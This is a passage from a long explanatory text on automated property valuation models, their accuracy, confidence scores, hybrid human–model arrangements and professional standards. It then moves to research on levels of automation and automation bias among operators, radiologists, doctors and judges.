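An automated valuation model (AVM) is a statistical model that estimates a property's value. In *Automated Valuation Models* (2021), the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), a professional body that regulates valuers in Britain and elsewhere, repeats its working group's 2008 definition. By this definition, an AVM estimates the value of a given property on a given date and gives a measure of the estimate's accuracy, "without human intervention post-initiation". The phrase covers only the calculation, since people still choose the data, build the model and decide when to run it.

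Many AVMs use a hedonic method, which treats a house as a bundle of characteristics and puts a price on each. Suppose a developer collects several thousand recent sales in one town and fits this equation to them:

price = £62,000 + £2,200 × floor area in square metres + £18,000 if there is a garage

The computer calculates the three amounts that bring the equation closest to the recorded prices overall. A house of 100 square metres with a garage is then valued at 62,000 + 220,000 + 18,000, or £300,000. The £2,200 is the estimated price of one more square metre when nothing else changes. It is lower than the average of £3,000 per square metre because the buyer also pays for the plot, which does not grow with the house.

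Working models use more variables, and some replace the equation with machine learning, which can capture patterns such as a garage adding more value in the suburbs than in the centre. The extra data may matter less than vendors suggest. Firms that test AVMs report that at most four or five characteristics still dominate the results, according to RICS's *Automated valuation models (AVMs)* (2022), which draws on the views of more than 120 people in the industry.

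Teikari and colleagues report that modern models can have median errors below 5% where there are plenty of recent sales. For houses worth £300,000, that would put at least half the estimates within £15,000 of the correct value. The median does not indicate how large the other errors are. Accuracy also falls quickly for unusual houses, in places with few sales and when prices are changing fast.

An automated valuation model (AVM) can only account for features recorded in its data. Usually nobody inspects the property, and RICS warns that an AVM often assumes average condition. Two matching semi-detached houses, one with a new kitchen and one with a rotten roof, would then get the same estimate. Some developers now use software that assesses disrepair from photographs, but it can only detect defects in the parts of the property that were photographed.

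### One remortgage, step by step

Mortgage lenders like automated valuation models (AVMs) because they are fast and cheap. For *Integrating automated valuation models (AVMs) with valuation services*, Downie and Robson (2009) interviewed managers at four banks and two building societies that together accounted for about a third of lending by members of the Council of Mortgage Lenders. The case below follows the kind of process they described, with invented figures.

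A homeowner wants to replace her mortgage with a new £180,000 one. The system first checks whether the lender's policy allows an automated valuation model (AVM) for this loan. Lenders set limits on loan size, property value and the ratio between them. They also exclude some properties because of their design, size, construction, age, postcode or legal title. Hers is an ordinary brick house in a town with many sales, so it passes. A thatched cottage would probably go straight to a valuer. In 2007 lenders considered only about half of British properties suitable for an AVM, and used one for about 3% of loans.

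The system then sends the details to the AVM, which returns an estimate of £300,000 and a confidence score. The loan is 60% of the estimate, and the policy allows up to 75% if the score is good enough. In that case, the lender uses the £300,000 and no valuer sees the case. Otherwise, the system refers the case to a valuer, who may check the figure from a desk or visit the house. The owner may never learn which method the lender used. In 2009, lenders used AVMs almost entirely for remortgages with no valuation fee, and borrowers knew little about them.

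A valuer had some influence on the automatic cases. The Financial Services Authority, then the UK regulator, required an independent valuer to oversee and sign off each lender's AVM policy. This valuer approved the rules for choosing houses but did not see the houses themselves. Only 4% of the 473 valuers who answered Downie and Robson's survey helped form such policies, although one policy could govern a very large amount of lending.

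The policy corresponds to the operating conditions in the driving standard, and the referral corresponds to the fallback. A mortgage application can wait a few days for a valuer, so this handover is far less dangerous than one on a motorway. But a case reaches the valuer only if something in the data triggers the referral. Subsidence that no database records will not lower the confidence score. After the Grenfell Tower fire in London, flats in many blocks needed certificates for their external walls, and RICS reports that the datasets behind AVMs lacked this information. An AVM could therefore have given a high confidence score to a flat that few banks would lend on.

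### Reading a confidence score

Some providers base the score on how many comparable sales there are, how recent they are and how closely they resemble the property. Others give a forecast standard deviation (FSD), the expected spread of the model's percentage errors around a benchmark, usually a sale price or a valuer's figure. Providers use different scales, so a lender cannot compare two scores without knowing what each measures. Only 10% of the valuers in the 2008 survey could interpret the score for an individual property.

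Suppose the £300,000 estimate has an FSD of 10%, which is £30,000. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the model is unbiased, meaning that it is not too high or too low on average, about 68% of errors are smaller than £30,000. So for about two houses in three with this estimate and this FSD, the benchmark would lie between £270,000 and £330,000. About 95% would lie between £240,000 and £360,000. (If the provider measures errors as a percentage of the sale price instead of the estimate, the 68% range shifts slightly, to between £273,000 and £333,000.)

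A lender cares mostly about overestimates, because one could leave it with a house worth less than the loan if the borrower stops paying. An underestimate costs it nothing in that case. The next table gives the chance, under the same two assumptions, that the benchmark is below the loan amount.

| Loan against an estimate of £300,000 | FSD of 10% | FSD of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| £180,000 (60%) | Less than 0.01% | 2% |
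| £225,000 (75%) | 0.6% | 11% |
| £270,000 (90%) | 16% | 31% |

This is why lenders set the loan ratio and the confidence limit together. A rough estimate may be good enough for a small loan, but even a fairly precise one is risky for a loan of 90% of the property's value. The top left figure is implausibly good, though, because the normal distribution doesn't account for a wrong address in the database or a mineshaft under the garden, and such mistakes probably cause most of the very large errors.

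If the model overestimates by 5% on average and the spread stays at 10%, the share of errors within £30,000 drops from 68% to about 62%. About four in five of the larger errors are then overestimates, which are the ones that hurt the bank. The FSD would not reflect this bias if the provider calculated it as the spread around the model's own average error.

A lender can check FSDs only across a group of houses, because one sale gives only one error. Of 1,000 houses with an FSD of 10%, about 680 should later sell for within 10% of their estimates, after allowing for any change in the market. A national test can mislead, because FSDs that are too high for flats in one city can offset FSDs that are too low for cottages elsewhere. Downie and Robson mention advice that lenders should therefore test by detailed location and type of property.

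An AVM's measured accuracy also depends on the benchmark. Sale prices vary with how badly the buyer wanted the house and how quickly the seller had to leave. Suppose prices scatter around market value by 6% and the model's own errors, independent of that scatter, have a spread of 8%. The measured FSD is then the square root of 6² + 8², or 10%, so some of the apparent error comes from the sale prices. If the benchmark is instead a valuer's figure, the model can look more accurate than it is, because a valuer who has already seen the AVM's estimate may drift towards it. RICS lists a related danger, that AVMs could become self-reinforcing without regular calibration against outside data.

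### Hybrids of model and valuer

Many arrangements fall between the fully automated loan and the traditional visit. Victoria Zillioux, of the consultancy Strategic Development Worldwide, classified the American ones in 2006, and Downie and Robson listed four British arrangements alongside hers. The table starts with the two British arrangements that involve no valuer in daily work, followed by Zillioux's five products.

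| Arrangement | What people do in the individual case |
|---|---|
| Wholly automated decision | Nothing |
| AVM with administrative check | Staff check that the figure looks sensible |
| AVM with desk review | A valuer checks the figure and can ask for a fuller valuation |
| AVM with additional comparables | The valuer also researches sales that the AVM's database lacks |
| AVM with appraiser adjustments | The valuer can also weigh things like a noisy neighbour, and change the figure |
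| AVM with inspection and photographs | A valuer or a trained technician visits the property |
| Desktop valuation with AVM engine | The valuer picks and assesses the comparable sales, and the AVM calculates from them |

The three products from desk review to adjustments have a clear order, because each includes everything in the one before. The order after that is less clear. An inspection adds a person at the house, but that person may be a technician with no say in the value. In the last row, the valuer chooses the evidence and the software does the calculation, which is nearly the reverse of a desk review. In terms of the four stages of automation, a person again does part of the information gathering, while the machine still does the analysis. It is not obvious whether this is more or less automated than an AVM whose figure a valuer may change after a technician's visit.

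The British versions also differed in how well the valuer knew the area. In one, a firm supplied smaller lenders with a central valuer who checked AVM figures without local knowledge. In another, a lender's own valuers around the country used their local knowledge to check cases that fell just outside its AVM policy. Both would rank about the same on a scale of automation, since in each a valuer reviews a computer's figure. But a valuer in another city has little information beyond the data the model has already used, while a local one may know that lorries use a street that looks quiet on the map to reach a quarry.

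RICS reprinted Zillioux's classification in 2021. A year later it described a looser spectrum without numbered levels. The spectrum runs from full automation, with procedures for choosing suitable properties and handling "edge cases", to a valuer doing the work and using an AVM as a second opinion or a source of comparable sales. The hybrids in between include desktop and drive-by valuations, virtual inspections, and visits by non-valuers who fill in a structured form. RICS repeated the worry about centralised desk staff who lack regional knowledge. It also wanted every process to include a statement of how it treats the property's condition, the fact most likely to be guesswork when an AVM is used alone.

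For each point on the spectrum, RICS asked whether a valuation professional signs off the figure under some set of standards, and what liability comes with it. The answers do not follow the order of the spectrum. A valuer might sign off an AVM's figure after a minute at her desk, while a thoroughly researched estimate might go to a client unsigned.

### Automating the tasks or replacing the method

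Commercial property is harder for AVMs to value because two offices on the same street may differ in their tenants, their leases and what the owner must spend on the lifts, and few offices are sold each year. Valuers often use discounted cash flow, which means forecasting the rent and costs for several years and converting them into a present value. In *A New Frontier of Valuation*, written for the Investment Property Forum, a British property investment body, Graham and Xiong (2026) distinguish two ways to use software in discounted cash flow valuations.

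In "valuation automation", software takes over tasks within the valuer's existing method. For instance, it reads the forty leases in an office building and lists the rents and expiry dates, which the valuer uses in her forecast. "Automated valuation" uses a different method to reach a figure. A machine-learning model might estimate the value of the same building from thousands of other records without forecasting its rent.

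The difference affects what a reviewer can check. If software has misread the end date of a lease, the valuer can open the lease and correct it. But if a model has estimated the value directly, she may see only the inputs and the output, and can do little except compare the result with her own opinion. Graham and Xiong think regulators will accept the first use more readily. The distinction is less clear than it seems, because traditional methods can also be opaque. RICS points out that a badly documented Excel workbook can be as opaque as a neural network, and mentions the view that a valuer's brain sometimes is too.

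Graham and Xiong then graded separate tasks instead of whole products. They used a language model to extract 50 tasks from RICS material and judged from their own research how far software could take over each one as of 2025.

| Share that software could do | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 51–100% | 7 | Checking planning permissions and legal title, drafting valuation reports |
| 1–50% | 31 | Inspecting property, researching comparable sales, building valuation models |
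| Automation unlikely in the near term | 13 | Negotiating, defending a valuation in court, supervising trainees |

The entries add up to 51 because recommending a suitable rent appears in both lower groups. The groups are also very wide, so a task that software could half do falls in the same group as one it could barely start. The report's summary describes the top group as seven tasks that may achieve full automation, although the group begins at 51%. The groupings are informed guesses by two researchers, who did not time any valuers or test any software.

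Still, the list separates tasks that a single level would merge. It puts preparing the documents for a mortgage valuation in the top group, providing the valuation in the middle group, and presenting it to the lender in the bottom group. A firm could truthfully advertise that AI writes most of its reports even if its valuers form every opinion of value themselves.

The list's timetable is cautious. Graham and Xiong expected AI agents to carry out only short sequences of tasks in the 2020s, under close supervision, and to threaten whole clusters of intellectual work by the 2040s. They also described experts as divided on whether real agents existed yet. That doubt soon became outdated, so some of the changes may come earlier than they predicted. Apart from the limits of the software, they saw an obstacle in access to data, because much of the data on commercial property is behind paywalls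 or in the owner's files.

None of these schemes is a numbered scale of automation like those engineers drew up for aircraft and undersea manipulators, and valuers don't seem to have one in general use. Australian valuers do have a set of four numbered levels, but it doesn't measure automation.

### Australia's four levels of assurance

The Australian Property Institute's *Levels of Property Valuation Advice* is a guide for the public, written because firms sell many different products as "valuations". It ranks these products from most to least assurance.

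| Level | Inspection | Who prepares the figure | What the client gets | Suggested uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Comprehensive report | Inside and out | Qualified, independent valuer | An opinion of value with full reasons | Tax, courts, sales within a family, financial reporting |
| 2. Limited or kerbside report | Partial, or from the street | Qualified, independent valuer | A valuation with stated limits | Updating an earlier valuation |
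| 3. Desktop report | None | Qualified valuer, from records and photographs | An indicative value | Monitoring, refreshing a report |
| 4. Automated estimate | None | An AVM or AI tool | A price estimate | Curiosity, tracking a portfolio |

The first three levels differ in how much of the property the valuer saw. At level 4, unlike level 3, no valuer takes responsibility for the figure. The institute puts chatbots that estimate house prices at level 4 with AVMs because, it says, they do the same thing and have the same limitations.

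The assurance levels can be mistaken for levels of automation because their numbers rise as the human part shrinks. A valuer who looks at a house only from the pavement and works out its value by hand is at level 2, though none of her work is automated. A valuer who inspects every room, uses software to find comparable sales and draft the report, and then forms her own opinion can be at level 1. The direction of the scale may also confuse readers who know the driving standard, because a level 4 car can drive itself, whereas the institute advises people not to rely on a level 4 estimate for anything serious.

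The boundary between levels 3 and 4 depends on how the valuer works. Companies sell desktop reports under names such as "hybrid AVM" and "valuer-assisted AVM", and the institute counts these as level 3 if a qualified valuer "genuinely prepares the report". Readers can't tell from the product's name whether the valuer prepared the report or only glanced at the AVM's figure and passed it on.

Even a report based on an inspection may not suit every purpose. Australian banks use a short report called PropertyPRO, for which a valuer inspects the house inside and out, but the institute considers reports prepared for a bank unsuitable for tax or family disputes. The bank wants to manage its lending risk quickly and at a reasonable cost, while a court may want to read years later why the valuer preferred one comparable sale to another.

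The institute's rule is that accuracy falls as inspection becomes more limited. That is plausible for any particular house, because someone inside it can see problems such as damp. But the guide gives no error rates for the four levels, and the institute represents the valuers who benefit from the rule. The ranking is more convincing as a statement of accountability, because levels 1 to 3, unlike level 4, involve a named professional with insurance and a disciplinary body.

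### When a model's output counts as a valuation

In 2009 RICS's global standards, known as the Red Book, contained one minor reference to AVMs, and Downie and Robson found it unclear whether the standards covered the new desktop products. The 2025 edition is clearer, according to the passages reproduced in RICS's *AI or Automated Valuation Model* (2025). An AVM output does not comply with the standards if no valuer has applied professional judgement to it. If a RICS member applies judgement to the output, the result counts as a written valuation.

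So the same £300,000 figure can start as a bare AVM output and later become a valuation without changing. RICS warns valuers about the implications of both accepting and altering an AVM's figure. The quoted rules set no minimum amount of judgement, so a valuer could approve many figures very quickly.

The Red Book incorporates the International Valuation Standards, and Australian valuers also follow the concepts of those standards, but the two professions differ on what counts as a valuation. The Australian Property Institute requires a physical inspection for anything called a valuation. It considers level 1 the only level that can fully meet the international standards, says that level 2 may fall short of them, and never treats a desktop report as compliant under its own rules. A British valuer who reviews an AVM's figure at her desk and applies her judgement has therefore provided a written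 valuation, while an Australian who does the same work has provided an indicative assessment. The level of automation is the same in both cases, and neither the software nor its accuracy explains the difference in status.

American valuers, called appraisers, work under the Uniform Standards of Professional Appraisal Practice (USPAP), which the Appraisal Standards Board writes. According to the New England Real Estate Journal (NEREJ), the board first issued guidance on AVMs in 1997, as Advisory Opinion 18, and added Advisory Opinion 37, on computer-assisted valuation tools, to the 2018–2019 edition. Advisory Opinion 41, the board's replacement for both, also covers machine learning and other AI. The board published a second draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 13 April, the National Association of Appraisers (NAA, 2026) reported. It has since adopted the opinion and retired the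 two older ones, according to Jeff Hogan in *Why Advisory Opinion 41 Matters to Real Estate Appraisers*.

The opinion explains how existing duties apply to new tools. The first draft, as summarised by the Texas Appraiser Licensing and Certification Board (TALCB), made four main points. A tool's output is not an appraisal conclusion, and the appraiser remains responsible when using a tool. A credible analysis depends on relevant, sound data, however large the dataset or clever the software. Appraisers must understand the basic statistics behind any result they rely on. They should record enough in their files and reports to explain how they reached their conclusions.

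Hogan describes the adopted version in much the same way. Appraisers need not be software engineers, but they must understand a tool's method well enough to know whether its results are credible. Hogan is chief appraiser at Valligent, a valuation company, and writes that the opinion validates his group's approach, so he has an interest in presenting the opinion as friendly to technology. He and the Texas regulator agree on the main point, that only the appraiser, not the tool, can comply with USPAP.

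The duty is therefore the same whether the software suggests three comparable sales or produces the whole report. The requirement to understand the method may be harder to meet. If American appraisers today know no more about confidence scores than British valuers did in 2008, many of them will need to learn how an FSD works before they can rely on one.

### How far human appraisers agree

All these rules treat a professional's judgement as the safeguard, and valuers rate that judgement highly. More than three-quarters of respondents to Downie and Robson's survey agreed that AVMs are inadequate for loans because nobody inspects the property, and that local knowledge makes surveyors more accurate. Respondents were self-selected, and most expected AVMs to take some of their work. A fairer comparison of valuers with AVMs requires a measure of how consistent valuers are with each other.

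A 2019 study by Eriksen and colleagues, summarised by Teikari and colleagues, identified 8,531 American properties that two different appraisers had valued, on average 82 days apart. Floor area should be the easiest thing to agree on, since it takes only a measuring device and some arithmetic. The two reports differed on it by more than 100 square feet (about 9 square metres) for a quarter of the properties, and by more than 1% for 59.4% of them. Extensions built between the two valuations are unlikely to explain differences in so many properties.

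Teikari and colleagues estimate that a discrepancy of this size could change a valuation by $20,000 to $50,000. They seem to assume that each extra square foot is worth as much as the average one, or $200 to $500. As the hedonic equation showed, an extra unit of space usually adds less than the average unit, so the effect is probably smaller, but it is still enough to matter to somebody borrowing close to the limit.

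Appraisers also grade a property's condition and quality on scales of one to six. According to the same summary, the two appraisers gave the same grade only 32.3% of the time for condition and 26.2% for quality. These rates are strangely low, because if most ordinary houses belong in two or three middle grades, appraisers who picked among those at random would agree between a third and half of the time. The figures for floor area are easier to believe, and are enough to show that a house can be recorded incorrectly even when a qualified person visits it.

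The study, as summarised, compares the facts that appraisers recorded and gives no spread for their final values, so it cannot show whether appraisers are more accurate than an AVM. It does affect how to interpret an AVM's errors, because models learn partly from records that surveyors and estate agents made. If the database has the floor area wrong by 9 square metres, the equation above will be off by nearly £20,000, apart from any error in the equation itself. A valuer who measures the house can correct the recorded area, but can also introduce a new error.

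Appraisers also tend to favor valuations that support the agreed sale price. When a buyer applies for a mortgage, the appraiser normally knows the price in the contract. According to Teikari and colleagues, researchers at Fannie Mae, which buys American mortgages from lenders, found that this knowledge led appraisers to value an additional 23% of properties at or above the contract price, compared with the predictions of unbiased models. Mortgages on homes valued at exactly the contract price also had somewhat higher default rates, which suggests that some of those valuations should have been lower. An AVM that does not use the contract price avoids this bias, but an appraiser who reviews the AVM's estimate again starts with somebody else's number.

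## What the person does at each level

At each level, the person has a role, such as choosing among options, approving a proposal or monitoring for problems. Designers use the level to predict how well a person will perform that role. Researchers have tested this prediction mostly with students at simulated control panels, and a few times with pilots, air traffic controllers and nuclear plant operators. Experiments on doctors, judges and valuers have seldom compared levels, but they show how differently professionals can perform at the same level.

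### Eighteen experiments

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 18 experiments on how people perform as automation increases. Each experiment had compared at least two amounts of automation on the same task, such as finding faults in a simulated plant or directing drones.

They counted one system as more automated than another if it worked at a higher level within the same stage, covered a later stage, or both. Software that recommends a manoeuvre therefore counts as more automated than software that only predicts a collision. They didn't have to rank a system that was higher at an early stage against one that was higher at a late stage, because none of the experiments compared such a pair. These pairs have no agreed order, as the hospital's bed tool and its rival showed.

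For each experiment, the team ranked the systems by level of automation and again by how well people performed with them. They measured how closely the two rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the rankings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they have no relation.

| What the experimenters measured | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
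| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation helped people while it worked. When it failed and they had to do the job by hand, those who had been getting the most help tended to do worst. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The results for workload are less consistent. Half of the 12 experiments found that more automation made the work feel lighter, but two found a strong effect in the opposite direction. One of those was Endsley and Kaber's own 1999 experiment, in which situation awareness also improved with more automation.

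Six of the experiments compared software that only helped people understand the situation with software that also helped them choose what to do. In these, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues therefore proposed a critical boundary between the second stage of automation, analysis, and the third, choosing an action. A person who still chooses the actions has to keep track of why each one is needed, and needs that knowledge when the software stops. Onnasch and colleagues advised designers who worry about people having to take over from the software to leave them some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

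The boundary is plausible, and it agrees with the low decision level that Parasuraman and colleagues recommended for air traffic control. But the −0.90 correlation seems to come from only two of the six experiments, which also tested people after a breakdown. The correlations in those two experiments were −0.82 and −1, and members of the same Berlin team ran both.

The pooled figures do not measure how much worse people became, because many of the original papers left out the statistics needed for that. The meta-analysis recorded only whether each difference was statistically significant and treated the others as ties. Complete breakdowns are also unusual in professional work. Software that reads scans seldom stops in the middle of a report, and is more likely to give a wrong answer that looks just like its right ones. The meta-analysis grouped errors from following wrong advice with questionnaire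 scores and other measures of situation awareness, so its figure of −0.29 mixes automation bias with several other things.

### Licensed operators

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, objected that the 18 experiments were a poor guide to complex work. Fourteen used students as participants. In two others, military personnel directed simulated drones, which was not quite their own job. Only two tested professionals at their usual work. Among air traffic controllers, more automation was not significantly related to any of the six measures. Among airline pilots, it was associated with better performance, but their results did not cover a breakdown of the automation.

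These studies are weak evidence against the lumberjack effect, though. One of the drone experiments had six participants and the other had three at each level. Experiments that small can easily miss a real effect, and the meta-analysis would record the miss as a correlation of zero.

Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, had better evidence of their own. Their 2018 paper, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, reanalysed four experiments in nuclear power plant simulators.

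The oldest study, from 1998, raised doubts about whether complex work has a level at all. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification from records of the plant's automatic devices, using the number of devices involved, how long each was active, and how often operators had to take over from one manually. No formula they tried matched the experts' classification, and they could produce almost any classification by choosing a suitable formula. An automatic valve, a shutdown sequence and a human operator may all be operating in the same minute, so the result depends on how much weight the formula gives to each.

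In a 2009 experiment, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators helped when something failed. The experimenters expected operators to lose track of what was happening. They screened the data and found 17 probable cases, compared with 127 in which the operators had kept up. After process experts examined the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected performance losses had not occurred. The study was exploratory, so this result is suggestive at best.

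The other two experiments, both from 2002, tested software that guides operators through the steps of a procedure and can carry out some of them. In the first, more automation made routine work more efficient and had no detectable effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning mention that the participants were mostly engineers working alone and did not have to use the software. However, a table in the same slides lists the participants as licensed operators.

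*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports the second experiment. Eight licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator at four levels of automation, the lowest being none. Situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Workload and the crews' handling of failures did not change significantly.

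Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues raised five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. A valve in the plant failed, while the procedure software kept working. The awareness questionnaire asked operators which measurements were important, and an experienced operator may know that without knowing whether a particular valve is open. The operators' own ratings suggested that they did feel more out of touch with more automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning had played this down. Eight crews may have been too few to detect a difference. Because nobody had measured routine performance, the experiment could not compare it with performance after a failure.

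The objection about the valve matters most for the professions. The experiment tested only crews whose software worked properly while the plant went wrong. Their situation is like that of a radiologist whose software reads the scan correctly while the patient gets worse. Crews could do well in that situation but badly when the software skips a step, which is like a radiologist's software missing the tumour. Still, plant failures are common enough that designers need to know how crews perform in both situations.

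Another nuclear experiment found the opposite effect on awareness. *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures. With the most automated version, operators performed well under a lighter workload, but their awareness fell. *Impact of Automation* (Balfe) examined a complex control task outside the nuclear industry. Workload fell as automation rose, even during disruptions, and performance varied least between people at the highest level. A middle level gave much of the benefit, possibly at a lower cost.

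The evidence is fairly consistent that people do better with automation while it works, but the evidence on what they lose depends on who they are, what fails and how the experimenters measure awareness. Endsley's *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation* describes a further difficulty, the automation conundrum. The better and more reliable the automation becomes, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to take over. Watching a system that is wrong every week would therefore be a rather different task from watching one at the same level that is wrong every two years.

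### The exchange over Kaber's article

In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published an article by David Kaber on the problems with levels of automation, followed by replies. Kaber, who had helped devise one of the best-known schemes, wanted to repair it. He accepted that experiments on levels gave inconsistent results and that theories of how people process information might not describe what operators do. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), he again proposed collecting descriptions of how people respond to different levels and using them to build more detailed frameworks.

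He used the driving standard as his example. According to EE World, he thought level 3 should give the person more to do than SAE's version does, including some navigation and some monitoring of both the road and the system. Drivers with those jobs would presumably be better prepared to take over, but they would have less reason to buy the system than one built to SAE's level 3, which lets them look away from the road.

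Kaber also argued for keeping the levels until something better was available, because designers find them useful. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a model that predicts badly is not useful to someone designing a nuclear control room. They doubted that more detail would help, since 65 years of research had not produced the human performance data that even the simple versions need. They suspected that the concept itself was faulty.

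They also reported on two industries that tried to use levels of automation. Several airlines had written policies that set a fixed order of levels for their pilots. But pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight computer on and off in different combinations, which can't be ranked from less to more automation. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. In oil drilling, a technical group spent five or six meetings on the ten levels and Endsley and Kaber's scheme. The speaker at a 2014 workshop asked whether anyone in the room was finding the idea useful, and nobody was.

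The defenders conceded different points. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, kept the trade-off between routine performance and failure, but argued that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others would meet some of Kaber's concerns. Sheridan doubted that anyone could make a science of dividing work between people and machines, and expected that large systems would still be designed mostly through experience, art, and trial and error. Canellas and Haga (2020) report that he also considered the American road safety regulator's categories for automated cars a key example of levels that do not suit their context. *Automation and the Human Factors Race to Catch Up* (2018) sided with Kaber, but called for more complex laboratory experiments and for studies of people using automation in ordinary life.

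Jamieson and Skraaning seem right that the level of automation alone is a poor predictor of what an expert will do. But their experiments are too small to refute the weaker claim that people who stop making a certain kind of choice get worse at making it when they suddenly have to. For professions that require long training, the weaker claim matters more. No one in the exchange had tested it on people reading scans, sentencing defendants or valuing houses.

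### Doctors given wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. For each image, the system suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a breast image looks. The experimenters had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

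| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists all worked at level 4 of the ten, since the computer proposed one answer and the radiologist decided. When the suggestions were correct, the three experience groups performed almost equally well. When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated on average between two and three of the 12 images correctly, and very experienced ones between five and six. A hospital that tested its radiologists only with correct suggestions would therefore learn very little about which of them could catch wrong ones.

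The experiment compared right advice with wrong advice, so it does not show exactly how the radiologists would have done alone. Some of the 12 images may have been difficult even without wrong advice. Nobody's treatment depended on the answers, but nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, which should have made the radiologists more cautious. A commercial product would presumably make fewer mistakes, so its users would have fewer reminders to check.

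Training people to use AI does not seem to be a full remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to judge its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The experimenters had put errors into three of the six recommendations for half the doctors and added none for the other half.

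The doctors with clean recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with faulty ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 7 to 21. The doctors didn't have to read the recommendations, and they could also use their ordinary reference sources. The trial was small, and it used written cases, whereas a real patient might have mentioned another symptom that counted against a wrong diagnosis. But it tested the kind of general chatbot that doctors already consult, and its results show the same basic pattern as the mammogram results.

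### After the software is switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can analyse the video and draw a box around anything suspicious. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened to doctors' unaided work after such software arrived at four Polish centres. From late 2021, the centres used the software on some days but not others. The paper compares 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI.

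Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a drop of six patients in every 100 (95% confidence interval roughly two to ten). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a lack of basic training does not explain the fall.

Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that operators would lose skills they no longer used, but three months is quick for that. The doctors may have lost the habit of searching more than the ability, for example by getting used to waiting for a box to appear. The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so other explanations are possible. The patients may have differed in ways the investigators could not adjust for, or the doctors may have been busier. Nobody has shown how long the drop lasts or whether it happens elsewhere.

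Both groups of colonoscopies were at level 1, because no computer took part in either. If the software did cause the fall, then a doctor's performance at level 1 depends partly on the level at which she worked recently. A scale that describes one procedure at a time cannot record this effect.

### Good advice turned down

People also ignore software that is right. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI system's estimates of how likely various diseases were. The system alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet on average its estimates did not make them more accurate. They gave the estimates too little weight compared with their own opinion and treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same image. High-confidence estimates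 made the radiologists more accurate, but uncertain ones made them less accurate.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which fifty American doctors worked on written cases, half with access to GPT-4 and half with only their usual resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 on its own, with prompts the researchers had written, scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Rejecting good answers doesn't fully explain why the doctors with GPT-4 did worse than GPT-4 alone. Some of them probably put their questions badly and never saw an answer as good as the one the researchers obtained.

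So professionals in the same role, who see a machine's opinion and then decide, trust it too much in some experiments and too little in others. Dratsch's radiologists saw a single category, while Agarwal's saw probabilities, which need more interpretation. Ziadeh and Knoche describe a similar split when a system overloads users with information. Some follow its recommendations to save effort and others stop using it, and researchers do not yet understand why. A hospital might reasonably respond to automation bias by telling its doctors to be more sceptical, but they might then ignore good advice and more patients might die.

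### Judges and valuers

Researchers can count errors in medical experiments because they know the diagnosis, but they usually cannot in studies of judges. In the early 2000s, Virginia introduced a score that estimates whether a person convicted of certain nonviolent crimes will reoffend, so that judges could keep low-risk offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac examined court records to see how judges used the score.

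The score led judges to give shorter sentences to defendants with low scores, and longer ones to those with high scores, than they would have before. But overall Stevenson and Doleac found no clear fall in either imprisonment or reoffending. One reason was that judges often sentenced young defendants more leniently than the score suggested. Youth raises the score because young people reoffend more, but many judges also regard youth as a reason for mercy.

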